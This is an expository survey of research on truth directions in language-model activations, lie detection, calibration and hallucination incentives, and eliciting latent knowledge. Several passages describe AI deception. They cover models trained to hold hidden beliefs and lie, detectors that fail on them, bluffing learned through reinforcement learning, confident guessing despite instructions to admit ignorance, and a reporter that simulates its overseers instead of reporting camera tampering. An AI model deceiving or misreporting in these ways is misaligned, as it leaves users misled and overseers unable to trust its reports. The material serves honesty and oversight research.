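Even in the later layers, the probes worked best on facts that a model can recall. Poulis and colleagues also tested statements that took more steps to check but relied on the same knowledge about cities. Probes still worked on two facts joined by "and", and on "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille", which a model can solve by checking both cities. But a probe trained on the two-city version had an AUROC of 0.57 when the list had five cities. Similarly, a probe trained on arithmetic with one operation, such as 37 + 15 = 52, did much worse with two operations and worse still with three.

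A probe can't find an answer that the model hasn't worked out, and Poulis and colleagues did not check whether their models (of 2 to 9 billion parameters) could do the harder tasks. But inability can't be the whole explanation, because a probe trained directly on the five-city lists reached 0.82. The model had some information about which of those statements were true, but in a different direction.

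Instructions in the prompt also changed the direction. When the prompt asked "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact, the best direction was almost perpendicular to the one for the bare sentence, and probes trained on bare sentences failed in some layers. Different wordings of the question gave closely aligned directions. The question also helped some probes generalise. A probe trained on two-operation sums transferred weakly to facts about cities without the question, but had an average AUROC of 0.96 on those facts when the prompt asked for an assessment. This may be because a model has little need to judge a sentence it is reading, and does so properly only when asked.

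Context has a related effect. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, compared a model's activations just before it wrote something true about a statement and just before it wrote something false. The difference between the two is a truth vector v for that statement. They computed v with and without a relevant passage in the prompt, and measured the angle θ between the two versions:

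cos θ = (v₁ · v₂) / (|v₁| |v₂|)

The vectors were roughly perpendicular in early layers and came closer together in the middle layers, but they never coincided. Passages that contradicted what the model had learned in training turned the vector further than passages that agreed with it.

A belief ought to respond to evidence, so some change is welcome. But if a model revises its belief about a statement, we would expect the statement's representation to move from one end of a truth direction to the other while the direction itself stays fixed. The vectors may also partly reflect what the model was about to write, because the prompts told it whether to support or reject each statement.

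Probes also transfer unevenly between subjects and datasets. Mishra and colleagues trained probes on medical exam questions written in textbook prose, then tested them while changing one thing at a time. Rewriting the questions as patients' messages, clinical notes or slang lowered AUROC by about 0.10 on average, while moving to unfamiliar specialties lowered it by only about 0.03. Moving to two other collections of medical questions lowered it by 0.12 and 0.21. They tested whether format explained the drop by putting questions from the harder collection into the original format, and found that it did not. They suspect that the probes partly depended on how a dataset was built.

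The differences between kinds of truth may be larger. Poulis and colleagues report that Ying and colleagues (2026) place truth directions on a spectrum from general to specific, with limits on transfer between empirical, logical and fictional truth. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, computed directions for science exams, high-school biology questions and TruthfulQA. Across five models, no two of these directions had a cosine above 0.31, and most pairs were close to perpendicular. (A cosine of 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.)

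Most of these tests use statements that researchers wrote. In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) created more realistic statements, including some that depended on the model's own answers. They only partly confirmed the earlier findings, and generalising to the model-generated statements remained difficult. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) identify three flawed assumptions in earlier methods and propose a probe with more than two classes. Adding classes seems sensible, because a model may not represent an obscure statement as either true or false, and an ordinary probe has to label it as one of them.

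### True, likely, widely said, or someone's opinion

A probe can read a property from a network that has no dedicated representation of it. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) show in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that a linear probe can read almost any smooth property of the inputs if they are combined in enough random ways. In their simulation, an untrained network about 100 units wide was enough. They recommend tests such as running the probe in reverse to see how much of the activations the property explains, and checking whether the probe works under new conditions. The image models they tested did better than random networks, but the models' activations were not organised mainly around the probed properties.

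This objection is weaker for facts than for images. A picture contains the position of an object, so a random network can preserve it. The sentence "Dortmund is in Germany" doesn't contain the information needed to check it, so a probe that wasn't trained on statements about Dortmund can classify it correctly only if the network has learned something relevant. It is harder to determine what the network has learned, because several other properties correlate with truth on most test questions.

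| What a probe may be tracking | Where this differs from truth | What happened there |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the words usually go together | Negated sentences | Poulis and colleagues found reversed scores in early layers and good ones in middle layers. |
| What people widely say | Popular misconceptions | Armstrong and colleagues found that a direction from science exams helped only a little. |
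| What a speaker in the text thinks | Prompts that include someone's opinion | Farquhar and colleagues found that methods without labels picked up the opinion. |

Popular misconceptions, such as those in TruthfulQA, are a natural test of whether a direction represents what is true or what is widely said. The science-exam direction raised TruthfulQA scores by 5 to 13 percentage points over the baseline, while directions from TruthfulQA itself raised them by about 40. The exam direction should have done better if it represented truth in general. But a direction trained on TruthfulQA may partly track the word "no", which is often the right answer there.

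"Likely" is the closest rival. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, propose that probes for correctness really track how probable the model's own answers are. For a question q, they define the mass of an answer a as the total probability of all the continuations that amount to giving that answer:

m(a) = Σ P(y | q), summed over every continuation y that gives answer a

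Researchers trained probes to pick correct answers, using two sets of questions. In one set, the model already ranked the correct answer first, and in the other it ranked a wrong answer higher. The labels marked the correct answer in both sets. In all 12 combinations of four models and three datasets, probes trained on the first set beat a baseline that picked the answer whose words had the highest average log-probability. Probes trained on the second set did worse than that baseline.

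Yu and colleagues also trained probes on pairs of wrong answers, labeled only by which one the model preferred. On science exam questions, such a probe for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model chose the correct answer 78% of the time, compared with 50% for the baseline.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that a probe reads truth directly, but weaker evidence against the idea that it reads belief. When a model prefers a wrong answer, it may well believe that answer. Training questions built from its mistakes would then label as correct the answers it disbelieves, and even a probe that read belief perfectly would come out reversed if trained on those labels. To separate what a model believes from what it is likely to say, researchers need a model that reliably says something it does not believe.

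Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs, which showed up in their written reasoning and carried over to other tasks. Four kinds of lie detector worked on 31 models of very different sizes that were only prompted to lie, and they worked better on the more capable ones. On the 13 trained models, the detectors that used activations or output probabilities did much worse. A judge that read the model's reasoning still reached 82% balanced accuracy, partly because Cooney had used that reasoning to confirm the beliefs. Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

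The proposal that probes track likely answers would help explain this. Training a model to lie makes the lie the likely answer, while prompting it to lie may leave its usual preference easier to detect. This explanation may be incomplete, because a probe can still detect the truth in some models that have learned to bluff through reinforcement learning.

### Knowledge that the answers leave out

If activations contained only what a model was likely to say, a probe could never know more than the output. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, set out to test this. They measure knowledge of a fact by taking every pair of one correct and one incorrect answer and counting how often a scoring method ranks the correct one higher:

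K = (pairs with the correct answer ranked higher) / (all pairs)

Two correct phrasings and three wrong answers make six pairs, so a method that gets five right scores 5/6. External scoring methods may use only the model's output probabilities, including the probability it assigns to "True" when shown an answer and asked to check it. Internal methods may also use the model's activations. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal method scores clearly higher than every external one.

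Gekhman and colleagues asked three models about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels, and sampled 1,000 answers to each question. A linear probe on the activations scored higher than any external method they tried. The relative gap averaged 40%, but was 57% for a Gemma model and 14% for a Llama model. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above all the wrong ones even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) similarly reports that linear models trained on a few dozen labelled examples often estimated economic statistics better than the language model's written answers did.

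Part of the gap may come from an unequal comparison, because the probe learned from labelled examples of the same kinds of question, while the external methods had none. Nobody can try every external method, so a better way of asking the model could always shrink the gap.

Armstrong and colleagues showed that a model's measured accuracy can depend heavily on how its answers are obtained. They computed a difference-of-means direction from only 50 questions and used it to choose between multiple-choice answers. Across five small models, this method beat the model's own choices by up to 32 percentage points on factual questions and by 38 to 52 points on TruthfulQA. They concluded that models contain more information about correctness than their outputs reflect.

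This conclusion depends on what counts as the model's own choice. Armstrong and colleagues scored each answer by the average log-probability of its words, which depends on the answer's phrasing as well as on whether the model represents it as correct. By that measure, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model got 48% on the science exam, against 80% for the direction. Yu and colleagues found almost the same gap in a closely related Qwen model, but a probe trained only on that model's preferences between lettered options, without the correct answers, reached 79%. So the model's output would probably have revealed the same knowledge if the model had been asked to choose a letter. The direction's advantage also disappeared outside multiple choice. When the model wrote its own answers to trivia questions and the direction was used to choose among them, accuracy fell slightly, from 36.0% to 35.3%, which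 Armstrong and colleagues attributed to the different answer format.

Other recent comparisons mostly find small gains from using activations. On medical questions, the probes of Mishra and colleagues beat measures based on uncertainty and on agreement between repeated answers, but only matched the model's own "Yes" or "No" when it was asked whether an answer was correct. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) added activations to a detector that already used a range of output signals, which raised AUROC by 0.0016 to 0.0596, with the smallest gains on a task where the detector was already nearly perfect. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared activations with features of the question, such as the difficulty of its category. Activations improved predictions of whether the model would answer correctly by at most about three percentage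 points. The paper points out that activations must encode refusal because the model decides whether to refuse, but correctness depends on the world and is something "the model need not represent".

Together these results suggest that models sometimes store facts, especially obscure ones, that their ordinary answers miss, but that careful questioning recovers many of them. A model that fails to state a fact it has stored is not necessarily being dishonest. If it never produces the right author in 1,000 attempts, it may have the same problem as a person who can't recall a name they would recognise at once.

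### Four criteria for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for a belief-like representation, which they call accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* proposes the same four. Each is a matter of degree, and the experiments now provide evidence about all of them.

Accuracy applies only to questions we would expect the model to get right. Herrmann and Levinstein leave out disputed matters such as free will, because nobody could label them. Truth directions meet this requirement well for simple facts but less well for statements that take several steps to check, although we should expect less of small models there. Accuracy is the easiest requirement to meet by accident, because the other properties a direction might track instead of truth can all produce it.

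The evidence on coherence has improved the most. A coherent representation gives a statement and its negation opposite truth values, represents "A and B" as true only when both parts are true, and gives a sentence the same value after rephrasing. The probes that Levinstein and Herrmann tested failed on negation, and so do probes in early layers. In the middle layers of newer models, probes trained on plain affirmative facts handle both negations and conjunctions, though changes of style moderately reduce their accuracy. Coherence alone wouldn't identify a model's belief, since a representation of what Alice thinks can also be coherent.

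The evidence is weakest for uniformity, which requires the same method of reading the representation to work across subjects, so that we could use a probe trained on cities to learn what a model believes about medicine. Probes transfer between medical specialties, but less reliably to new datasets, multi-step problems and popular misconceptions. Herrmann and Levinstein treat this requirement as partly practical. A model might track truth piecemeal and still have beliefs in some sense, but it would lack a single representation that we could use to check them. They also allow that better techniques could find a common pattern where current probes find separate directions. Uniformity matters more for detecting dishonesty than this suggests, because the aim is to learn what a model believes on questions that nobody could include in the probe's training data.

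The remaining requirement, use, is that the model should rely on the representation as a person relies on a belief. The interventions of Marks and Tegmark are evidence for this, as is the finding by Adarsh and colleagues that pushing activations along truth vectors reliably flipped a model's outputs. But flipping an output doesn't show that the direction represents truth. Yu and colleagues built a steering vector to favour correct answers by subtracting activations for wrong answers from those for correct ones. The vector helped whichever answer the model already preferred, right or wrong, so it may have been strengthening that preference rather than representing truth.

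A believer's actions also depend on its aims. A liar needs true beliefs as much as an honest speaker does, so researchers cannot test whether a model uses a representation as a belief simply by looking for more true statements. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a better test, in which someone about to go out in the rain asks a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers push the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, and the model then recommends the newspaper, the representation has affected a decision in the way a belief would. Interventions so far have mostly changed a model's answers to questions, where belief is hardest to distinguish from likely output.

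## Calibration: telling what is known from what is guessed

Yiu and colleagues think "hallucination" is the wrong word for a language model's false statements. The word implies that whoever hallucinates can usually tell real perceptions from false ones, but in their view models do not distinguish true representations from false ones. We can test this without looking inside a model. If they are right, a model's confidence in its answers should be unrelated to whether those answers are correct.

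A speaker is calibrated if the things they call 90% likely turn out to be true 90% of the time, and likewise for every other level of confidence. For example, if a calibrated model answers 100 questions and says it is 70% sure of each answer, about 70 of the answers should be correct.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| 60% | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| 20% | 20 | 4 | 16 |

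The model in the table is perfectly calibrated, but so is a model that gives the same answers with 67% confidence every time, because 67% of the answers are right. The second model's confidence gives no hint of which answers to trust. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) distinguishes calibration from discrimination, the ability to give right answers more confidence than wrong ones. AUROC, the score researchers use for probes, also measures discrimination. It is 0.81 for the model in the table (counting ties as half) and 0.5 for the model with constant confidence. If models could not tell true from false, their AUROC would be about 0.5.

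### Whether models can predict their own errors

The first evidence came from *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Araki and colleagues, 2020), which tested three models of the time, including GPT-2, and found that the probabilities they gave to answers were poorly calibrated.

Two years later, researchers at Anthropic reported better results in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). Larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions when the questions were in the right format. Results were encouraging when models answered open questions and then estimated the probability that their answers were true. The researchers also trained models to predict whether they would know an answer before proposing one. This ability partly carried over to new kinds of task, but the predictions were less well calibrated there. The predicted probability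 of knowing the answer rose when the prompt contained a relevant source or a hint for solving a mathematics problem, as it should if the predictions respond to evidence.

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 tested the model on multiple-choice questions with options A to D, before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. After imitation training alone, the probability GPT-4 gave to an option closely matched how often that option was right, but the match was worse after reinforcement learning. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints the comparison.

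This may be partly because the two kinds of training reward different output probabilities. Suppose a model's evidence makes option A 70% likely and each of three others 10% likely. Imitation training rewards the model for giving A a probability of 70%. But if it picks its answers with those probabilities, it will be right only 0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 52% of the time, whereas always choosing A would make it right 70% of the time. Training that rewards right answers therefore pushes the probability of A towards 100%. The model could still represent internally that A is only 70% likely, but its output probabilities would no longer show it.

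More recent measurements are mixed. Yona and colleagues report that researchers can extract well-calibrated confidence from modern models, and that reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, express their confidence better than other models. They also cite growing evidence that later training makes models overconfident. In the studies they review, AUROC is mostly between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. A 2024 study found an average of 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task, and a 2025 study found 0.68 to 0.72 for GPT-4o-mini writing biographies.

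These figures are well above 0.5, so the strong version of the claim is false. Models distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones, though imperfectly. Most of the figures come from models that are now old, and current ones may do better. A model could make some of these distinctions by judging the question rather than its own knowledge, since obscure topics produce more errors. The results in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* are consistent with this.

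When a model's confidence doesn't perfectly separate its correct answers from its errors, withholding doubtful answers to reduce errors also removes correct ones. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that answers 25% of questions wrongly and has an AUROC, a measure of this separation, of 0.71. To get its error rate down to 5% by withholding its least confident answers, it would have to give up 52% of its correct answers. With an AUROC of 0.85 it would still give up about 28%, and the loss would fall below 5% only at 0.95 or more. They conjecture that no method can perfectly separate a model's truths from its errors, which would explain why developers tolerate so many errors. This may be too pessimistic about future models, since it rests largely on results so far.

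### Why a good predictor of text invents birthdays

Adam Kalai and colleagues asked the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They argue that imitation training should produce errors like this even if every sentence in the training text is true.

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the birthday of someone it has never read about. But text about such people still states their birthdays. A model that predicts this text well should give a high probability to a date following "was born on", split about evenly among the 365 dates. Text sampled from these predictions will state a specific date and be wrong about 364 times out of 365.

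How often this happens depends on how many facts are missing from the training text. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate this kind of quantity by counting the examples that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthday statements in a large sample of text are about people whose birthday appears only once, about 20% of further birthday statements will be about people whose birthdays don't appear in the sample. So facts seen once matter mainly as a sign of how many were never seen. A model may memorise the facts it has seen once and still make errors at this rate on the rest.

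In the simplified setting that Kalai and colleagues analyse, the model's error rate is, with at least 99% probability, no lower than

s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, m is the number of possible wrong answers, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated as a predictor of text. With s = 0.2, m = 364, N = 100 million and δ = 0, the minimum is about 18%. Imitation training tends to make δ small, because if a model gave some group of texts too much probability overall, scaling that probability down would reduce its loss.

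*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had already argued that a model with good predictive performance should hallucinate even under ideal conditions. The newer analysis adds prompts and allows the model to say "I don't know". It doesn't imply that every system must make errors. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that answered questions from a database and said "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate, though it would predict text poorly.

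The theorem explains why models state falsehoods without implying that they can't tell when they are guessing. A model that gives all 365 dates the same probability is as uncertain as it should be. It misleads the user by giving one date without indicating that the other 364 were equally likely. DeepSeek-V3's three different answers suggest that it was in roughly this position, and anyone who asked more than once could have noticed.

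### Grading that rewards a guess

Later training could teach a model to admit that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing because of how developers grade them. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined marked answers right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". Under this scheme, a guess with a 1% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.01, while "I don't know" scores zero. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty. RLVR creates the same incentive during training if its reward depends only on whether the answer is right.

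Their remedy is to subtract points for errors and to state the penalty in the question. Let a right answer earn 1 point, "I don't know" earn 0, and an error cost t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. A model with a probability p of being right expects to gain

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

by answering. Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t. Answering therefore pays only when p is above t. The table shows what this means for a model that is 70% sure.

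| Threshold t | Cost of an error | Expected score from answering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.20 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −2.00 |

Kalai and colleagues give the penalty at a threshold of 0.75 as 2, but their formula makes it 3. School examinations have used penalties of this kind, including earlier versions of the American SAT. A high threshold favors cautious models and a low one favors bold models, but if the threshold is stated, a single model can adapt to it and be the best under all of them.

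The incentive is real, but it is less clear how much of the problem it explains. Developers do not have to train for the benchmarks they report, and users may also prefer confident answers. A penalty for errors also cannot help when a model is highly confident in a wrong answer.

### Rewarding an honest probability

The threshold rule determines only whether a model should answer, so when t is 0.75, a model that is 76% sure and one that is 99% sure both answer. To reward accurate reports of confidence, we need a proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster expects to score best by reporting exactly what they believe.

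The Brier score is the simplest example. If a forecaster reports a probability r, the penalty is (1 − r)² if the answer is right and r² if it is wrong. A forecaster whose real belief is p expects a penalty of

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

The first part doesn't depend on the report, and the second is zero only when r = p. For a belief of 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an expected penalty of 0.21, while reporting 1 gives 0.30. Some reasonable-looking rules lack this property. If the penalty were the distance between the report and the outcome, the expected penalty would be 0.42 for reporting 0.7 and 0.30 for reporting 1, so the forecaster would do better by exaggerating.

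The Brier score also rewards discrimination. The calibrated model in the first table has an average penalty of 0.149. The model that always assigns 67% confidence has a penalty of 0.221, and a model that gave the same answers, all with 99% confidence, would have 0.324.

The loss used in imitation training, −log p, is a proper scoring rule, which is why models are often well calibrated right after that training. But the loss scores predictions of the next piece of text. On an exam question, the next piece of text is usually the right answer, so a calibrated prediction of the text is also a calibrated judgement about the answer. On popular misconceptions, such as the belief that breaking a mirror brings bad luck, a calibrated prediction of the text gives too much probability to the false answer because people often repeat it.

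Developers can instead apply a proper score to whether the answer is true, and researchers have trained forecasting models with Brier rewards. There is a trap when the model chooses its own answer. The smallest possible expected penalty is p(1 − p), which is zero when p is 1 but also when p is 0. A model could therefore get a perfect score by giving an obviously wrong answer and reporting 0% confidence. Adding a point for a correct answer removes the trap, because the expected reward becomes

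p − p(1 − p) − (r − p)² = p² − (r − p)²

The reward now favours choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting the model's true confidence in it. Experiments are needed to show whether training produces this behaviour and whether it carries over to other questions.

### How often current models guess

The company Artificial Analysis tests how often models answer when they should admit ignorance. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced the test, which asks difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models have no access to search. The instructions tell them to give just the answer, and that it is better to admit not knowing than to get it wrong. The "hallucination rate" is

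wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + refusals to answer)

so it leaves out the questions that a model got right. It estimates how often a model gives a wrong answer when it can't give a right one.

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives October rates for four models, and Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) adds two from November.

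| Model | Reasoning effort | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Maximum | 55% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Maximum | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

A low rate is not an achievement by itself, because a model that never answers has a rate of zero. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on an earlier version of the test, at 1%, according to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*. The rate also depends on the questions. Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 15% on that earlier version, before Artificial Analysis removed public and overly easy questions and added new ones.

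Right and wrong answers are more informative when considered together. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and 11% of the remaining 42% incorrectly, or about 5% of the total. Claude Opus 5.5 has a net score, right answers minus wrong ones, of 48 and a hallucination rate of 50%, which implies about 65% right and 17% wrong. So Opus gave about 7 more right answers per 100 questions than Carbon, and about 13 more wrong ones. If the two models knew the same facts, only about a third of the extra answers would have been right. Under a penalty of 1 per error, which is the threshold rule with t = 0.5, those answers would have lost more points than they gained.

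Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports an earlier comparison on the older version, in which Argon got 50% right with a 15% rate and GPT-6 Astra got 63% right with a 51% rate. Their net scores were almost even, at 42 and 43. Argon's caution had prevented about as many right answers as errors, which fits the trade-off that Yona and colleagues describe.

### What the spread says about training

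Carbon and Opus 5.5 scored within a point of each other on Artificial Analysis's overall ability index in October, yet one guessed more than four times as often as the other. Jackson and colleagues had already found that larger models get more facts right but do not reliably have lower hallucination rates. The rate can also change quickly between one company's models. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), it fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy, and it has since risen again with GPT-6.2 Astra.

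All these models share imitation training, so it can't account for differences this large. Choices in later training probably do, though we can't tell which ones from the published scores. A developer can change how confident a model must be before it answers, make the model better at judging what it knows, or do both. Artificial Analysis now bases 5% of its overall index on the hallucination rate and 10% on accuracy on the same test. Developers who want a high ranking therefore have some reason to discourage guessing, as Kalai and colleagues had hoped.

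A high rate doesn't show that a model is dishonest, because the test scores a bluff and a sincere mistake the same way. It also forbids explanation, so a model can't give its best guess and say that it is unsure. But the models had been told to admit ignorance. There is also evidence that they are moderately good at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, which suggests that they could have recognised some wrong answers as doubtful instead of presenting guesses as knowledge.

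Yona and colleagues propose separating the two cases with a standard they call "faithful uncertainty", under which the confidence a model expresses in words should match its internal confidence. They measure internal confidence by how likely the model is to give a conflicting answer if asked again. They describe meeting this standard as a form of honesty. A model that is confident and wrong has made an honest mistake, which only more knowledge can fix, while a model that sounds certain of an answer it would change if asked again has misreported its own state. They argue that a model can in principle meet this standard because the information it has to report is already inside it.

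This is an attractive way to extend honesty from plain beliefs to degrees of belief, but its weak point is how it measures internal confidence. Training that rewards right answers pushes a model to always give the answer it rates most likely, so it may give the same answer every time even when its evidence makes that answer only 70% likely. It would then count as faithful if it sounded certain.

Yona and colleagues also warn that a model could learn to sound uncertain without its hedges reflecting what it knows, for instance by hedging whenever a question mentions something obscure. The usual way of teaching a model to hedge makes this more likely. If the training examples say "I don't know" in reply to a question that this particular model could answer, the model learns to deny something it knows. If a model's hedges predicted its errors better than another model could from the question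 alone, that would suggest the hedges reflect its own state.

### Calibration and concern for truth

Shah and Velleman hold that a belief must be regulated for truth. A model's confidence shows some of this regulation, since it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones and rises when the prompt contains a useful source. This is better evidence of regulation than accuracy is, because a model could recite true sentences without tracking how well supported they were.

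A model can be perfectly calibrated without any interest in finding out more. This is true of a model that assigns 50% to heads on every coin toss, and also of one that assigns 50% to answers it could look up. The Brier score does reward looking. A belief of 0.5 has an expected penalty of 0.25, and a clue that moves the belief to either 0.8 or 0.2 reduces this to 0.16. A model rewarded this way would therefore score better by gathering evidence when it could, but, like the agents that Kosoy and colleagues considered rewarding for naming blickets, it would have no reason to investigate anything that nobody was going to score. Tests like AA-Omniscience can't distinguish such a model from one that is interested in finding out more, because they don't allow search and the model can only answer or decline.

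## Training a model to report what it knows

Even if a model represents the right answer to a question and roughly how confident it should be, its developers still have to train it to tell the user. If they ask it many questions and reward the answers that a person judges to be right, the model can earn the same reward by learning to report what it knows or by learning what that person will accept.

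### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical model that has learned to predict what cameras and other sensors will show. A planning program uses the model to search for actions whose predicted results look good. Some of these actions would tamper with the cameras so that they showed happy people whatever was happening. The model may well represent the tampering, since the tampering determines the picture, but nothing in the picture reveals it. Getting the model to report such facts is the problem the paper calls eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK.

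The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a review of proposed solutions, uses the example of a camera that watches a diamond on a pedestal. Developers train a "reporter" to read a prediction model's internal state and answer questions about the diamond. An honest reporter reports what the model represents as happening. A human simulator instead answers with what a person watching the camera would conclude.

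| What happens | What the camera shows | Honest reporter: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it and hacks the camera | The diamond | No | Yes |

People can correctly label the cases without hacking, and in those cases the two reporters give the same answers. They disagree only when the camera has fooled the person, and if that person labels the case anyway, training penalises the honest reporter. A human simulator can mislead users without trying to, because it reports what people would think about the diamond when the user meant to ask about the diamond itself.

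### Why imitation leads to the simulator

Christiano's essay *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* considers the simplest plan, training a model on questions that people can answer reliably. The hope is that honest answering is natural to learn and will carry over to harder questions. The essay gives two reasons why a model might learn to predict human answers instead. If people make predictable mistakes in the training answers, a model that predicts those mistakes will score higher than an honest one. If the model already has to predict people for some other task, it can reuse that machinery, whereas honest answering may require new machinery to translate what the model represents into words.

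Imitation training makes it easy for a model to learn to simulate its evaluators instead of reporting what it knows. A language model has spent most of its training predicting what people will write, so it already has most of what it needs to simulate them. When GPT-3 answered that a broken mirror brings seven years of bad luck, it was in effect simulating a superstitious writer. Later training only has to change which people the model predicts. To report honestly, the model must also reliably say what it represents as true, and imitation training rewards this only where people write the truth.

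### The weather reporter

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) state this worry mathematically in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, using causal influence diagrams, which are graphs with arrows from causes to effects. Each node is a chance variable (some feature of the world), a decision or a reward. An arrow from a variable to a decision means that the decision-maker can see the variable before deciding.

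Their main example is an AI that answers questions about the weather from written reports. Its diagram has these nodes:

- M₁, M₂ and M₃ are the measured temperature, rainfall and wind speed.
- Y is whether the sun was shining, which affects the measurements.
- Q is the question.
- D is the AI's answer, with arrows from Q and the measurements.
- U is the reward, which depends on Q, the measurements and D.

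If Q asks for the temperature, U is 1 when the answer matches the report and 0 otherwise. No arrow runs from Y to U, because the developers can't base a reward on sunshine that nobody recorded.

A variable is observable for an agent if an arrow runs from it to the agent's decision, and latent otherwise. The sunshine is latent for the AI, though the AI can infer something about it from the temperature. It is also latent for the developers, so they can't train the AI on questions about it directly. Better instruments can make a latent variable observable. Astronomers could only infer Neptune's existence from irregularities in Uranus's orbit until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. But sharing the data isn't always enough, because a drone's operator may receive the same laser scans as the drone and still be unable to tell what objects they show.

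Friedl and colleagues call an AI "robustly capable" if it earns the highest possible expected reward however the circumstances change. Suppose the wind gauge jams at zero and the AI learns of this. If its reward depends on the real wind, a robustly capable AI will stop repeating the gauge's reading and estimate the wind from whatever else it knows.

### When honest answers are true answers

Friedl and colleagues define honesty using two diagrams, one of the world and one of the AI's beliefs about it. Pr_A denotes the probabilities in the AI's diagram, and o denotes everything the AI observes.

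- The answer "Y = y" is truthful if Y really is y.
- The answer "Y = y" is honest if Pr_A(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr_A(Y = y′ | o) for every other possible value y′.

Honesty in this sense means giving one's best guess. A reporter that thinks there is a 51% chance the sun was shining is honest if it says, without hedging, that the sun was shining, although it has misreported its confidence by the "faithful uncertainty" standard of Yona and colleagues. The definition suits the question "What is your best guess?", and Friedl and colleagues accept that a question about confidence would need a different one.

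They use two football referees to show how honesty and truthfulness can differ. One trusts linesmen who are right 99% of the time, and makes an honest mistake when they are wrong. The other has perfect linesmen but believes someone has bribed them, so overrules a correct call. The trusting referee lacked information, while the suspicious one had it but held a false belief about its source.

With enough information and an accurate picture of the world, the two properties coincide. Suppose that what the AI observes fully determines Y, and that its expected reward never falls short of the maximum by more than δ. An earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt implies that the AI's probabilities must then be close to the true ones, so that for some constant C,

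Pr_A(the true value of Y | o) ≥ 1 − Cδ

Once Cδ is below 1/2, the true value is more probable than any other, so the AI's best guess is always right. Every honest policy is then truthful and every truthful policy honest. (The theorem also assumes that the best answer varies with the circumstances and that answering affects nothing except the reward.)

The condition on information is hard to meet, since weather reports rarely settle whether the sun was shining. But rewarding truth can encourage honesty even when the AI is sometimes wrong. For example, a referee who is paid for each correct call, with every call checked by an infallible video system, does best by giving an honest best guess.

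Economists use similar incentives for honesty. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, bidders do best by bidding what the object is worth to them. This works only if the auctioneer hands over the object each time, just as a Brier score works only if somebody eventually checks the forecast. But ELK requires a model that stays honest after training ends, when nobody is checking and no reward follows.

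### The impossibility theorem

Real evaluators make mistakes, so Friedl and colleagues add an evaluator to the diagram. The evaluator forms its best guess about Y, and the AI gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches that guess. They call an AI that always gives the evaluator's guess an "evaluation simulator", because the evaluator does not have to be human.

If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the AI can learn to predict, then every robustly capable AI is an evaluation simulator. For example, an evaluator might call every dry day sunny. On a cold, dry day, the AI may assign sunshine a probability of only 30%, but the evaluator will give full reward for "sunny" and none for the honest answer, "not sunny".

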